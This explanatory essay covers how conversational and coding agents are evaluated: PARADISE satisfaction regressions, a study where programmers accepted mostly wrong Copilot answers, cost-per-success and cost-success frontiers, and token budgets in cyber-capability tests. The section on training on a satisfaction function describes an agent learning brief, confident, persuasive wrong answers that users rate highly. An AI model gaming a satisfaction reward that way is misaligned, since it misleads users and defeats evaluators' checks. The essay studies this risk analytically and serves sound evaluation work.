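They fitted one function to the whole survey and another to the four questions they thought reflected how well the dialogue was managed. The second pair of functions was:

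| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 76 | 68 |
| Factors that raised satisfaction | Believed completion (0.21) | Kappa (0.35), share of replies giving data (0.35) |
| Factors that lowered it | Replies that no data was available (0.61), replies steering users to available data (0.16) | Share of moves checking earlier information (0.35), share of abandoned requests (0.17) |
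| Variance explained | 59% | 46% |
| Variance explained with outliers included | 39% | 34% |

The two functions have no predictor in common. Hajdinjak and Mihelič think this is because their new dialogue manager was better at guiding people towards forecasts that existed, so users no longer held missing data against it. If they are right, the first function would have wrongly penalised the second version for missing data that its users didn't mind.

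Part of the difference may come from how the predictors were chosen. There were 25 candidates and fewer than 80 users in each experiment, so small changes in the data could put a different set in the final equation. For example, the share of replies giving data was a significant predictor in the first experiment too (p < 0.004), but backward elimination removed it. Chance probably doesn't explain the largest change, however, which is that the number of "no data" replies went from by far the strongest predictor in the first experiment to insignificant in the second.

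Kappa averaged 0.94 in the first experiment and 0.98 in the second. It measured the hidden human's typing errors and unauthorised corrections, so it could vary little and reflected almost nothing about the service. Hajdinjak and Mihelič therefore expected it to matter less than usual. It dropped out of both functions in the first experiment but has one of the largest weights in the second, even though it was closer to its maximum there.

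Standardising can produce this result because it stretches a narrow range of scores. Suppose 61 of the 68 users had a kappa of 1 and the other seven had 0.8. The mean would be 0.98 and the standard deviation about 0.06. With a weight of 0.35, a fall from 1 to 0.8 would lower predicted satisfaction by more than one standard deviation, although only seven users would provide evidence for that effect. An evaluator whose agents nearly always succeed should look at the few failures individually before relying on the weight for success.

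### Conversations without a task

Athena was a chatbot that talked with people about films, music and other subjects through Amazon's Alexa devices. It competed for the Alexa Prize, which judged chatbots by how long people talked to them and how they rated the conversation. For *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) had 32,235 rated conversations, more than a hundred times as many as the ELVIS study. They could not calculate kappa because casual chat has no answer key.

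A linear function like the one in PARADISE explained only 7.4% of the variance in ratings. The best model, a small neural network called DistilBERT, explained 13.6%. With so many conversations, a shortage of data can't be the main reason for the poor fit.

The comparison with ELVIS's 39% is somewhat unfair to Athena. ELVIS's callers answered a whole survey, and adding up several answers smooths out some of the noise. Athena's users were asked only how interested they were in talking to the chatbot again, and only about a fifth answered. The researchers also had no measure of speech-recognition errors, which had been the strongest predictor of satisfaction with ELVIS. They suspected that much of the remaining variation came from the users, because even conversations of three or four exchanges, too short to judge, received very different ratings.

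Later work has not predicted users' ratings much better. Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations*, combined conversation length, several trained models and a language model's ratings to predict users' ratings from a later Alexa Prize. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.404 with the users' ratings, which corresponds to about 16% of the variance. DistilBERT's correlation on Athena was 0.370, though the two studies used different conversations.

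Walker, Harmon and colleagues had far more success predicting how long people would talk. A model using features that any chatbot could log explained 86% of the variance in length, and they suggested length as a more reliable training target than ratings. But length had a correlation of only 0.134 with ratings, so the two share less than 2% of their variance, and length may be a poor measure of quality even though it is easy to predict. The same measurement can also deserve a positive weight in one product and a negative one in another. In 1997, PARADISE counted a longer call against a system, while the Alexa Prize later counted a longer chat as a success.

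### A coding assistant and an expert key

The studies so far mostly test whether a function predicts satisfaction. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) also checked whether satisfied users had received correct answers. They hired 49 programmers to work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on language models, to judge whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law on health data privacy. A typical requirement was that the program protect the integrity of its records, which no single automated test can establish.

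The assistant had to rate on a four-level scale how fully the program met each requirement, explain its reasoning and point to the relevant code. Two experts prepared the key independently and then settled their disagreements. After the researchers removed low-quality responses, 34 conversations remained.

| Part of the answer | Mean user rating (out of 4) | Score against the experts' key |
|---|---|---|
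| How fully the program meets the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 (F1) |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 (BERTScore) |
| Location of the code | 3.34 | 0.203 (F1) |

Users agreed with 91% to 94% of the assistant's answers. In one case, the requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords, and the user strongly agreed with an answer that cited a file that resets them.

The 0.520 in the last column is a BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are, so it doesn't mean that 52% of the reasoning was right. For the location of the code, the published precision is 0.151 and recall is 0.142. F1 can't be higher than the average of the two, so the score of 0.203 must come from a different set of cases or be a mistake. Those two figures give an F1 of 0.146, which makes the gap between ratings and accuracy wider.

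Recall on the four-level judgement was 0.418. If this is the average over the four levels, random guessing would score 0.25, and the chance-corrected score is 0.22. The assistant did somewhat better than guessing, while its users accepted more than 90% of its answers.

### Whether being right failed to predict satisfaction

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then fitted a PARADISE function to 32 of the conversations. They started with 21 predictors, and backward elimination left three:

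satisfaction = −0.583 × N(words per response) − 0.485 × N(information-giving turns) + 0.422 × N(proactive turns)

Task success is not among them, and the researchers concluded that the system's correctness did not predict satisfaction. This conclusion is much less well supported than their comparison with the experts' key, for two reasons.

The first is the measure of task success, which the researchers define as kappa calculated from a confusion matrix. Their values run from 0.55 to 1.80, but kappa cannot exceed 1, and they don't explain the calculation in their slides. The mean of 0.95 is also far too high for a measure of agreement with the experts, given how badly the assistant scored against the experts' key. The variable probably didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so we can learn little about correctness from its absence from the function.

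The sample is also too small for 21 predictors. Twenty-one columns of random numbers would on average explain about 68% of the variance in 32 ratings, and the real predictors explained 73%. Task success was the last predictor removed, with a p-value of 0.134. If its standard error was close to those of the three predictors that remained, its weight was about 0.25, positive or negative. ELVIS's weight on believed completion was 0.27, so the study can't distinguish between no effect of success and an effect as large as the one in ELVIS.

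The surviving weights are also uncertain. The number of information-giving turns had a correlation of 0.98 with the total number of turns, so we can't tell from the regression whether users disliked being given information or disliked long conversations. One conversation contained 12 of the study's 36 proactive turns, so that user's rating could have had a large influence on the weight for proactive turns. Going by the published elimination steps, the three predictors together explain about 37% of the variance, and nobody has tested them on new conversations.

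None of this affects the finding that users endorsed mostly wrong answers, because that finding doesn't use the regression. However, it relies on the experts' answer key and comes from one assistant and one specialised field. The programmers were judging whether unfamiliar code complied with a health-privacy law, where a plausible mistake is hard to spot. Users would probably notice more errors in work they know well.

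### When satisfaction is the right target

PARADISE treats user satisfaction as an agent's main objective, which is reasonable for some products because their users can judge the result well. When someone talks to a chatbot for fun, the developer is trying to produce enjoyment, and there is no correct answer to check against. Someone who asks an email agent to read a message aloud can usually hear whether it read the right one.

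Satisfaction can also reveal failures that don't show up in a success rate. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 20 assistants on simulated users with different needs. One user doubts themselves and asks the assistant to check any fact in question against the account or order record. Assistants had their highest average task score with this user (78.7) but their lowest score for meeting the user's needs (37.1). They often produced the required outcome without helping in the way the user had asked.

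The same benchmark shows a limit of this kind of measure. On health questions, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored 98.5 and 96.5 for meeting users' needs, but only 41.0 and 39.7 for asking about missing medical history. Patients who don't know what the assistant should have asked have no reason to be dissatisfied when it doesn't ask.

Errors that users don't notice are also hard to find in records of their complaints. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of user experience, records signs of dissatisfaction, including explicit complaints and users' attempts to get the conversation back on course. Long-windedness, misread intentions and incomplete tasks account for 63.8% of the failures, and factual errors for 6.8%. The low figure could mean that the assistants made few factual errors or that users missed most of them.

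Fitting a new function for each agent and group of users deals with weights that don't transfer, but even a function that predicted satisfaction perfectly would still score a convincing wrong answer as highly as a correct one. Walker wrote in the ELVIS paper that satisfaction alone fails to capture whether an agent helps people complete their tasks. Where users can't check the result, the evaluator also needs to score it against an answer key.

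### Training an agent on the function

Because ELVIS's function can score any call, Walker also used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's choices to raise a score. She scored all 219 calls, then worked backwards through each one to estimate how much every choice had contributed to the final score. The resulting agent always made the choice with the highest estimated value, apart from one small simplification in how it summarised messages. It told callers what to say, gave short summaries and began reading the first matching message without being asked. Six new users then made 18 calls to it.

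| Average per call | Training calls | Calls to the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (survey total) | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Believed completion | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Interruptions by the caller | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Caller's turns | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Time | 312 seconds | 369 seconds |

Satisfaction rose significantly (p = 0.047), but calls also became 18% longer. The function had no term for time or turns, so training did not discourage longer calls. These callers do not seem to have minded, but the added cost might matter to a company paying for the phone line.

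The function doesn't explain the improvement very well. The rise in believed completion adds only about 0.07 on the function's scale, recognition fell slightly, and the extra interruptions lower the predicted score. Actual satisfaction rose by about half a standard deviation, judging by Walker's test statistic. Some of that rise came from always telling callers what to say, since training calls run that way already averaged 28.9. The rest may reflect something the function doesn't measure, or six callers who happened to give generous ratings. The significance test appears to treat their 18 calls as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

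ELVIS could only choose among scripts that people had written, and none of those scripts invented a meeting or hid a mistake. A language model composes its own replies, so training can push it towards behaviour that nobody in the original data showed. The coding-assistant function makes this easy to see. Consider an assistant that returns nothing at all, with no words, no information-giving turns and no proactive turns. Using the study's means and standard deviations, the predicted satisfaction is

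−0.583 × (−1.23) − 0.485 × (−1.46) + 0.422 × (−0.49) = 1.22

standard deviations above average. On the survey's scale that is 35.7, when the average was 31.3 and the happiest user gave 37. No real user would be this pleased with silence. As in the earlier example of an agent that hangs up as soon as the caller speaks, the straight line extends to a case that no user rated.

Developers would notice if an assistant stopped replying, but they would find it harder to notice if it learned to give brief, confident and proactive answers that were wrong, because users might really rate it higher. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against training an agent on their function because they expect its inaccurate answers to become more convincing. Developers could detect an assistant that had stopped replying by collecting fresh satisfaction ratings after training, but to detect persuasive wrong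 answers they would have to compare them with an independent key.

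## Reporting cost for present-day AI agents

PARADISE took its weights from callers' ratings, so a cost mattered only if callers disliked it. Agents built on language models run up costs that their users may never notice. A coding agent can work for hours and process millions of tokens (fragments of text) before it returns anything. Providers charge for those tokens, so an evaluator can usually express cost in money without fitting a weight to it.

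### What an agent costs

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, multiply each resource that an attempt uses by its price and add up the results:

C = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + other charges

The other charges can include fees for tools and the wages of a person who checks the answer. The token cost also depends on how the provider bills. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input that the provider has already stored. An attempt that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $6 at full price, but $2.40 if 400,000 of the input tokens get the discount. An evaluator should therefore say whether the reported cost includes discounts.

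Token counts can mislead when models have different prices. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a third as many on coding tasks, so the two cost about the same per task. But a price cut makes dollar figures out of date without affecting token counts. It is best to publish both, with the date of the prices.

The agents that do best for the time they take may not be the ones that do best for the money they use. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares agents on time and money separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one of the best trade-offs between performance and time in one of the comparisons, but it is not among the four agents with the best trade-offs between factual F1 and money. Steps, such as tool calls, are easy to count but hard to compare, because one step may read a line of text and another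 may run a program for an hour.

Human checking can cost more than the agent. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the model's average cost as $1.67 per task across nine benchmarks. A checker who earns $30 an hour and spends six minutes on each answer would add $3 per task.

### Why a success rate needs a budget

An agent that can detect its own failures can raise its success rate by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ. Suppose one agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, while another costs $0.50 and succeeds 20% of the time. With $2 to spend on each task, the cheaper agent can make up to four attempts and succeeds on 59% of tasks, even though a table of single-attempt success rates would rank it far below the other agent. Because it stops at the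 first success, it spends $1.48 per task on average.

Retrying a task many times can greatly raise an agent's success rate. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites the programming system AlphaCode, whose success rate rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

Agents can also use a bigger budget within a single attempt, by reasoning for longer or taking more steps. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It also found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator who stopped every run at 5 million tokens would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

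Using more tokens doesn't always improve an agent's success rate. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. The higher setting gave an equal or lower success rate in 21 of them. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance stops rising past a certain number of tokens. But UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no such plateau, and gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The point at which more tokens stop helping probably depends on the tasks and the model, so an evaluator has to look for it each time.

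The most informative report is a curve of success against token budget, like those UK AISI publishes for budgets up to 100 million tokens. An evaluator who can test only one budget should state it and say how many runs reached the limit. A low limit can still be useful for comparing models. UK AISI caps runs at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do.

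### The cost-success frontier

A frontier shows the trade-off between cost and success without weighting either. An agent is on the frontier unless another agent is at least as good on both counts and better on one. If A succeeds on 60% of tasks for $1 and B succeeds on 55% for $2, someone who cares only about cost and success has no reason to choose B.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used a frontier of cost and accuracy to show that some well-known coding agents were needlessly expensive. They compared published agents with simple retry methods on the programming benchmark HumanEval. One method, "warming", reran a model up to five times when its program failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the best published agent. Two of the published agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and a third, LATS, cost over 50 times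 more. Simple retrying could match the gains that researchers had credited to planning and self-criticism, at least on these short problems.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard extended the approach in 2025 to nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. The most expensive model tested was on only one of the nine frontiers, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on seven and GPT-5 was on four. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

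The software around the model also affects cost, so a point on the frontier describes a model together with its software. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one browsing program cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their success rates differed by only two percentage points.

Kapoor and colleagues draw straight lines between the agents on the frontier and leave out any agent that falls below a line, because a user can send, for example, 30% of tasks to one agent and 70% to another and get an average cost and success rate between those of the two agents. That average is useful to a company with thousands of similar tasks, but not to someone with a single task.

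They also start the frontier at zero success for zero dollars, since anyone can choose not to use an agent. That is wrong for one of their nine benchmarks, the original τ-bench airline tasks, where an agent that does nothing passes 38%. The frontier there should start at 38% for zero dollars and exclude any agent that scores less.

Frontiers also depend on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they used dollars. Prices can also change quickly. OpenAI's o3 has become 80% cheaper since its release.

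The 2025 models are now old. The leaderboard's newer *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents with success rates from 32.1% to 83.1% and shows how well each handles faults and reworded prompts, but it doesn't include costs. Other evaluators have more recent cost figures. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 67 points on its index of coding agents, about the same as Claude Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task, which takes Fable 5 off the frontier. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 70, so it was on the frontier regardless of its cost.

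*Mint-Agent* (2026) reports that a specialised finance agent, Mint-Ag, got 60.5% of questions right at $0.21 each, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 56.8% right at $0.96. The developers tested their own agent, and the $0.21 is their estimate from the token prices of the model they built it on, not a selling price.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, plots every system's score against its cost per task because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects results for the same model at different reasoning settings, so readers can see how cost and score change with more reasoning. ARC Prize reports that the winning entry in its 2025 competition scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task.

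On ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the benchmark, scores no longer separate the best systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the agent Tycho as solving 100% of the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. Latent.Space (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the system had reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 by September. When several agents score close to 100%, the main remaining difference between them is cost.

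### Cost per success

A frontier can leave several agents in contention. Cost per success reduces each to one number by dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate. To see why, let V be the expected cost of getting a task done by trying until it succeeds. Each attempt costs C, and with probability 1 − R it fails and the user is back at the start:

V = C + (1 − R)V

V = C / R

An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per success. One that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $2.50 per success, so it is cheaper by this measure. Some evaluators prefer the reciprocal, successes per dollar (R/C), which gives the same ranking.

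The formula C/R gives the cost of retrying until success only if attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time, and the user can recognise a success. The first condition often fails because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt, always solves one task and solves another 10% of the time. Its average success rate of 55% gives a cost per success of $1.82. But getting each task done costs $1 for the easy one and $10 for the hard one, an average of $5.50. If the agent can never solve the hard task, retrying won't get it done at any cost. An evaluator should therefore run the agent several times on each task and calculate C/R separately for each.

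Erol and colleagues do this with their cost-of-pass measure. They ran ten models eight times on each question. Where a model never found the answer, or where a person would be cheaper, they replaced the model's cost with a human expert's estimated fee. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this fee was $58 per question.

The expert's fee dominates the results. On GPQA Diamond, the average cost of a right answer was $8.07 with OpenAI's o1 and $8.18 with the smaller o3-mini, although a single attempt cost about $0.25 with o1 and $0.01 with o3-mini. Most of the $8 pays experts for questions the models could not answer. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages, which halved the fee, a right answer cost less with o3-mini ($4.13) than with o1 ($4.24). Both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, but a lower fee generally favours cheaper models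 because it reduces the cost of their failures.

Cost-of-pass also assumes that checking answers is free. This is reasonable for a program with a good set of tests, but doubtful for graduate-level science, where checking an answer may take an expert nearly as long as working it out.

### Why guessers look cheap

Dividing cost by the raw success rate makes guessing look cheap. Erol and colleagues showed this by having a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, pick one of the four options at random on GPQA Diamond. Its cost-of-pass was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. The figure seems to assume that the guesser is right exactly a quarter of the time on every question. If they had scored it on eight attempts per question, like the other models, it would have failed all eight on about 10% of the questions. Paying the expert for those would raise its average cost-of-pass to about $5.80,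 still lower than any real model's.

Correcting the success rate for chance helps, but not reliably. The table shows how each remedy changes the cost per success on four-option questions for a guesser that costs $0.001 per answer and an agent that costs $0.10 per answer and gets 80% right.

| Measure | Guesser | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | $0.004 | $0.125 |
| Kappa, guesser gets exactly 25% right | undefined | $0.136 |
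| Kappa, guesser gets 26% right by luck | $0.075 | $0.136 |
| Raw success rate, plus $0.50 to check each answer | $2.00 | $0.75 |

A guesser that scores exactly at chance has a kappa of 0, so its cost divided by kappa has no finite value, and it correctly doesn't look cheaper than the agent. But on a test of 1,000 questions, a guesser gets at least 26% right about one time in four. Its kappa is then at least 0.013, and because its answers cost so little, it looks cheaper than the agent again. An evaluator who divides cost by kappa should therefore also require a minimum success rate well above chance.

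Including the cost of checking is a better solution when someone will have to check the answers anyway. If a check costs h, the cost per success becomes (C + h)/R. The guesser needs four checks for each right answer, so it is no longer cheap. Checking can also reverse the order of two agents that don't guess. If a check costs more than $0.50, the $2 agent that succeeds half the time has a lower cost per success than the $0.50 agent that succeeds 20% of the time. If checking is free and reliable, the guesser is a cheap way to get right answers.

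Erol and colleagues also suggest shuffling the options and counting a success only if the model answers correctly every time. Three shuffles are too few in this example, because the guesser still passes one question in 64 and costs $0.19 per success, compared with $0.41 for an agent that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest. With five shuffles, the guesser costs $5.12 per success and the agent $0.68.

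None of these remedies works for an agent that does nothing. It spends nothing and still passes some tasks, so its cost per success is zero. The evaluator has to calculate cost per success only on the tasks that require action.

### Taking the prices from a decision

Cost per success treats a failure as a wasted attempt and nothing more. In real use, a failure may annoy a customer, delay a project or lose money. If the agent gets one attempt at each task, the expected total cost is

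total = C + wT + (1 − R)F

T is the time the agent takes, w is the price of a unit of delay, and F is the price of a failure. F serves the same purpose as PARADISE's weight on success, but it is based on the decision at hand instead of a regression on ratings.

Suppose a railway company is choosing between a cheap agent and a careful one to change passengers' bookings. Each minute a passenger waits costs the company $0.10 in goodwill. In one version of the service, a clerk catches every mistake and corrects it for $5. In another, the passenger discovers the mistake on the train and the company pays $200 in compensation.

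| Agent | Cost of the run | Time | Success rate | Total, failure costs $5 | Total, failure costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.20 | 10 minutes | 90% | $1.70 | $21.20 |
| Careful | $1.50 | 2 minutes | 97% | $1.85 | $7.70 |

The cheap agent is the better choice when a failure costs $5, but the careful agent is better when a failure costs $200. Ranking by cost per success would put the cheap agent first in both cases, at $0.22 against $1.55. The two agents break even when the careful agent's extra cost equals the cost of the failures it prevents. With the cost of delay included, the careful agent costs $0.50 more per task and prevents seven failures per 100 tasks, so they break even at $0.50 / 0.07 = $7.14 per failure. Without the cost of delay, they would break even at $18.57.

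When failures are expensive, uncertainty in the success rates also has a larger effect on the cost comparison. If the company tested each agent on 100 bookings, the $13.50 difference in the last column has a standard error of about $6.90, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. A company needs to test agents on more bookings if each failure costs $200 than if it costs $5.

An agent's failures can differ in cost. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card number. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong card. Suppose every failure by the careful agent costs $200, while the cheap agent hands 9.5% of bookings to a clerk at $5 each and gets 0.5% wrong at $200 each. The cheap agent's total is then $2.68, compared with $7.70 for the careful one, even though the cheap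 agent fails more than three times as often. The evaluator should count each kind of failure separately and multiply each count by the cost of that failure.

A single combined score is justified for the railway company, because its own decision determines what failure and delay cost, but not for a public leaderboard, whose readers face different decisions. The leaderboard can publish each agent's costs, times and kinds of failure, along with the cost of a failure at which neighbouring agents on the frontier break even. On an earlier version of the finance benchmark, for example, *Mint-Agent* reports that the cheaper of its two agents scores 68.0% at $0.016 per question and the better one 76.0% at $0.090. The better agent is worth its extra cost to anyone who loses more than $0.93 from a wrong answer.

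Dollar prices are less useful to researchers who want to know whether a new design is an improvement. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues distinguished buyers, who need today's price, from researchers, who need a measure such as the amount of computing used, which doesn't change when a provider offers a discount.

### Budgets in safety evaluations

An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities, unlike a buyer, needs to know whether an agent could do something harmful for a determined person who can afford many attempts. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time at $10 per attempt would be useless for changing train bookings, but 45 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success for at most $450, and this person needs only one. Efficiency also matters less, because a frontier leaves out an agent that costs twice as much as another for the same result, and that agent may be the one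 a malicious user can get.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The costs and times below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
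| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The success rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one cost 61% less. An individual could afford either amount, which the success rate alone wouldn't have shown. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. That is the right choice for measuring capability, since a user might find a way around the safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, which may have lowered the costs.

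GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, so a person who stopped at that amount would have succeeded only about half the time. It succeeded in all 12 runs with a larger budget, but with so few runs the true success rate could be as low as 74%. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Constantin. Publishing the cost of every run would let readers calculate the share of runs that succeeded within any given budget.

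GPT-5.6 Sol's failures likewise apply only to the budget it had. The evaluator has to decide which users to worry about and test at a budget they could afford, which may be a few hundred dollars for a hobbyist and far more for a criminal group. The result also needs a date, because a fixed sum buys more each year and a task too expensive for a hobbyist today may be affordable by the next test. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a right answer on the competition problems in MATH-500 halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025.
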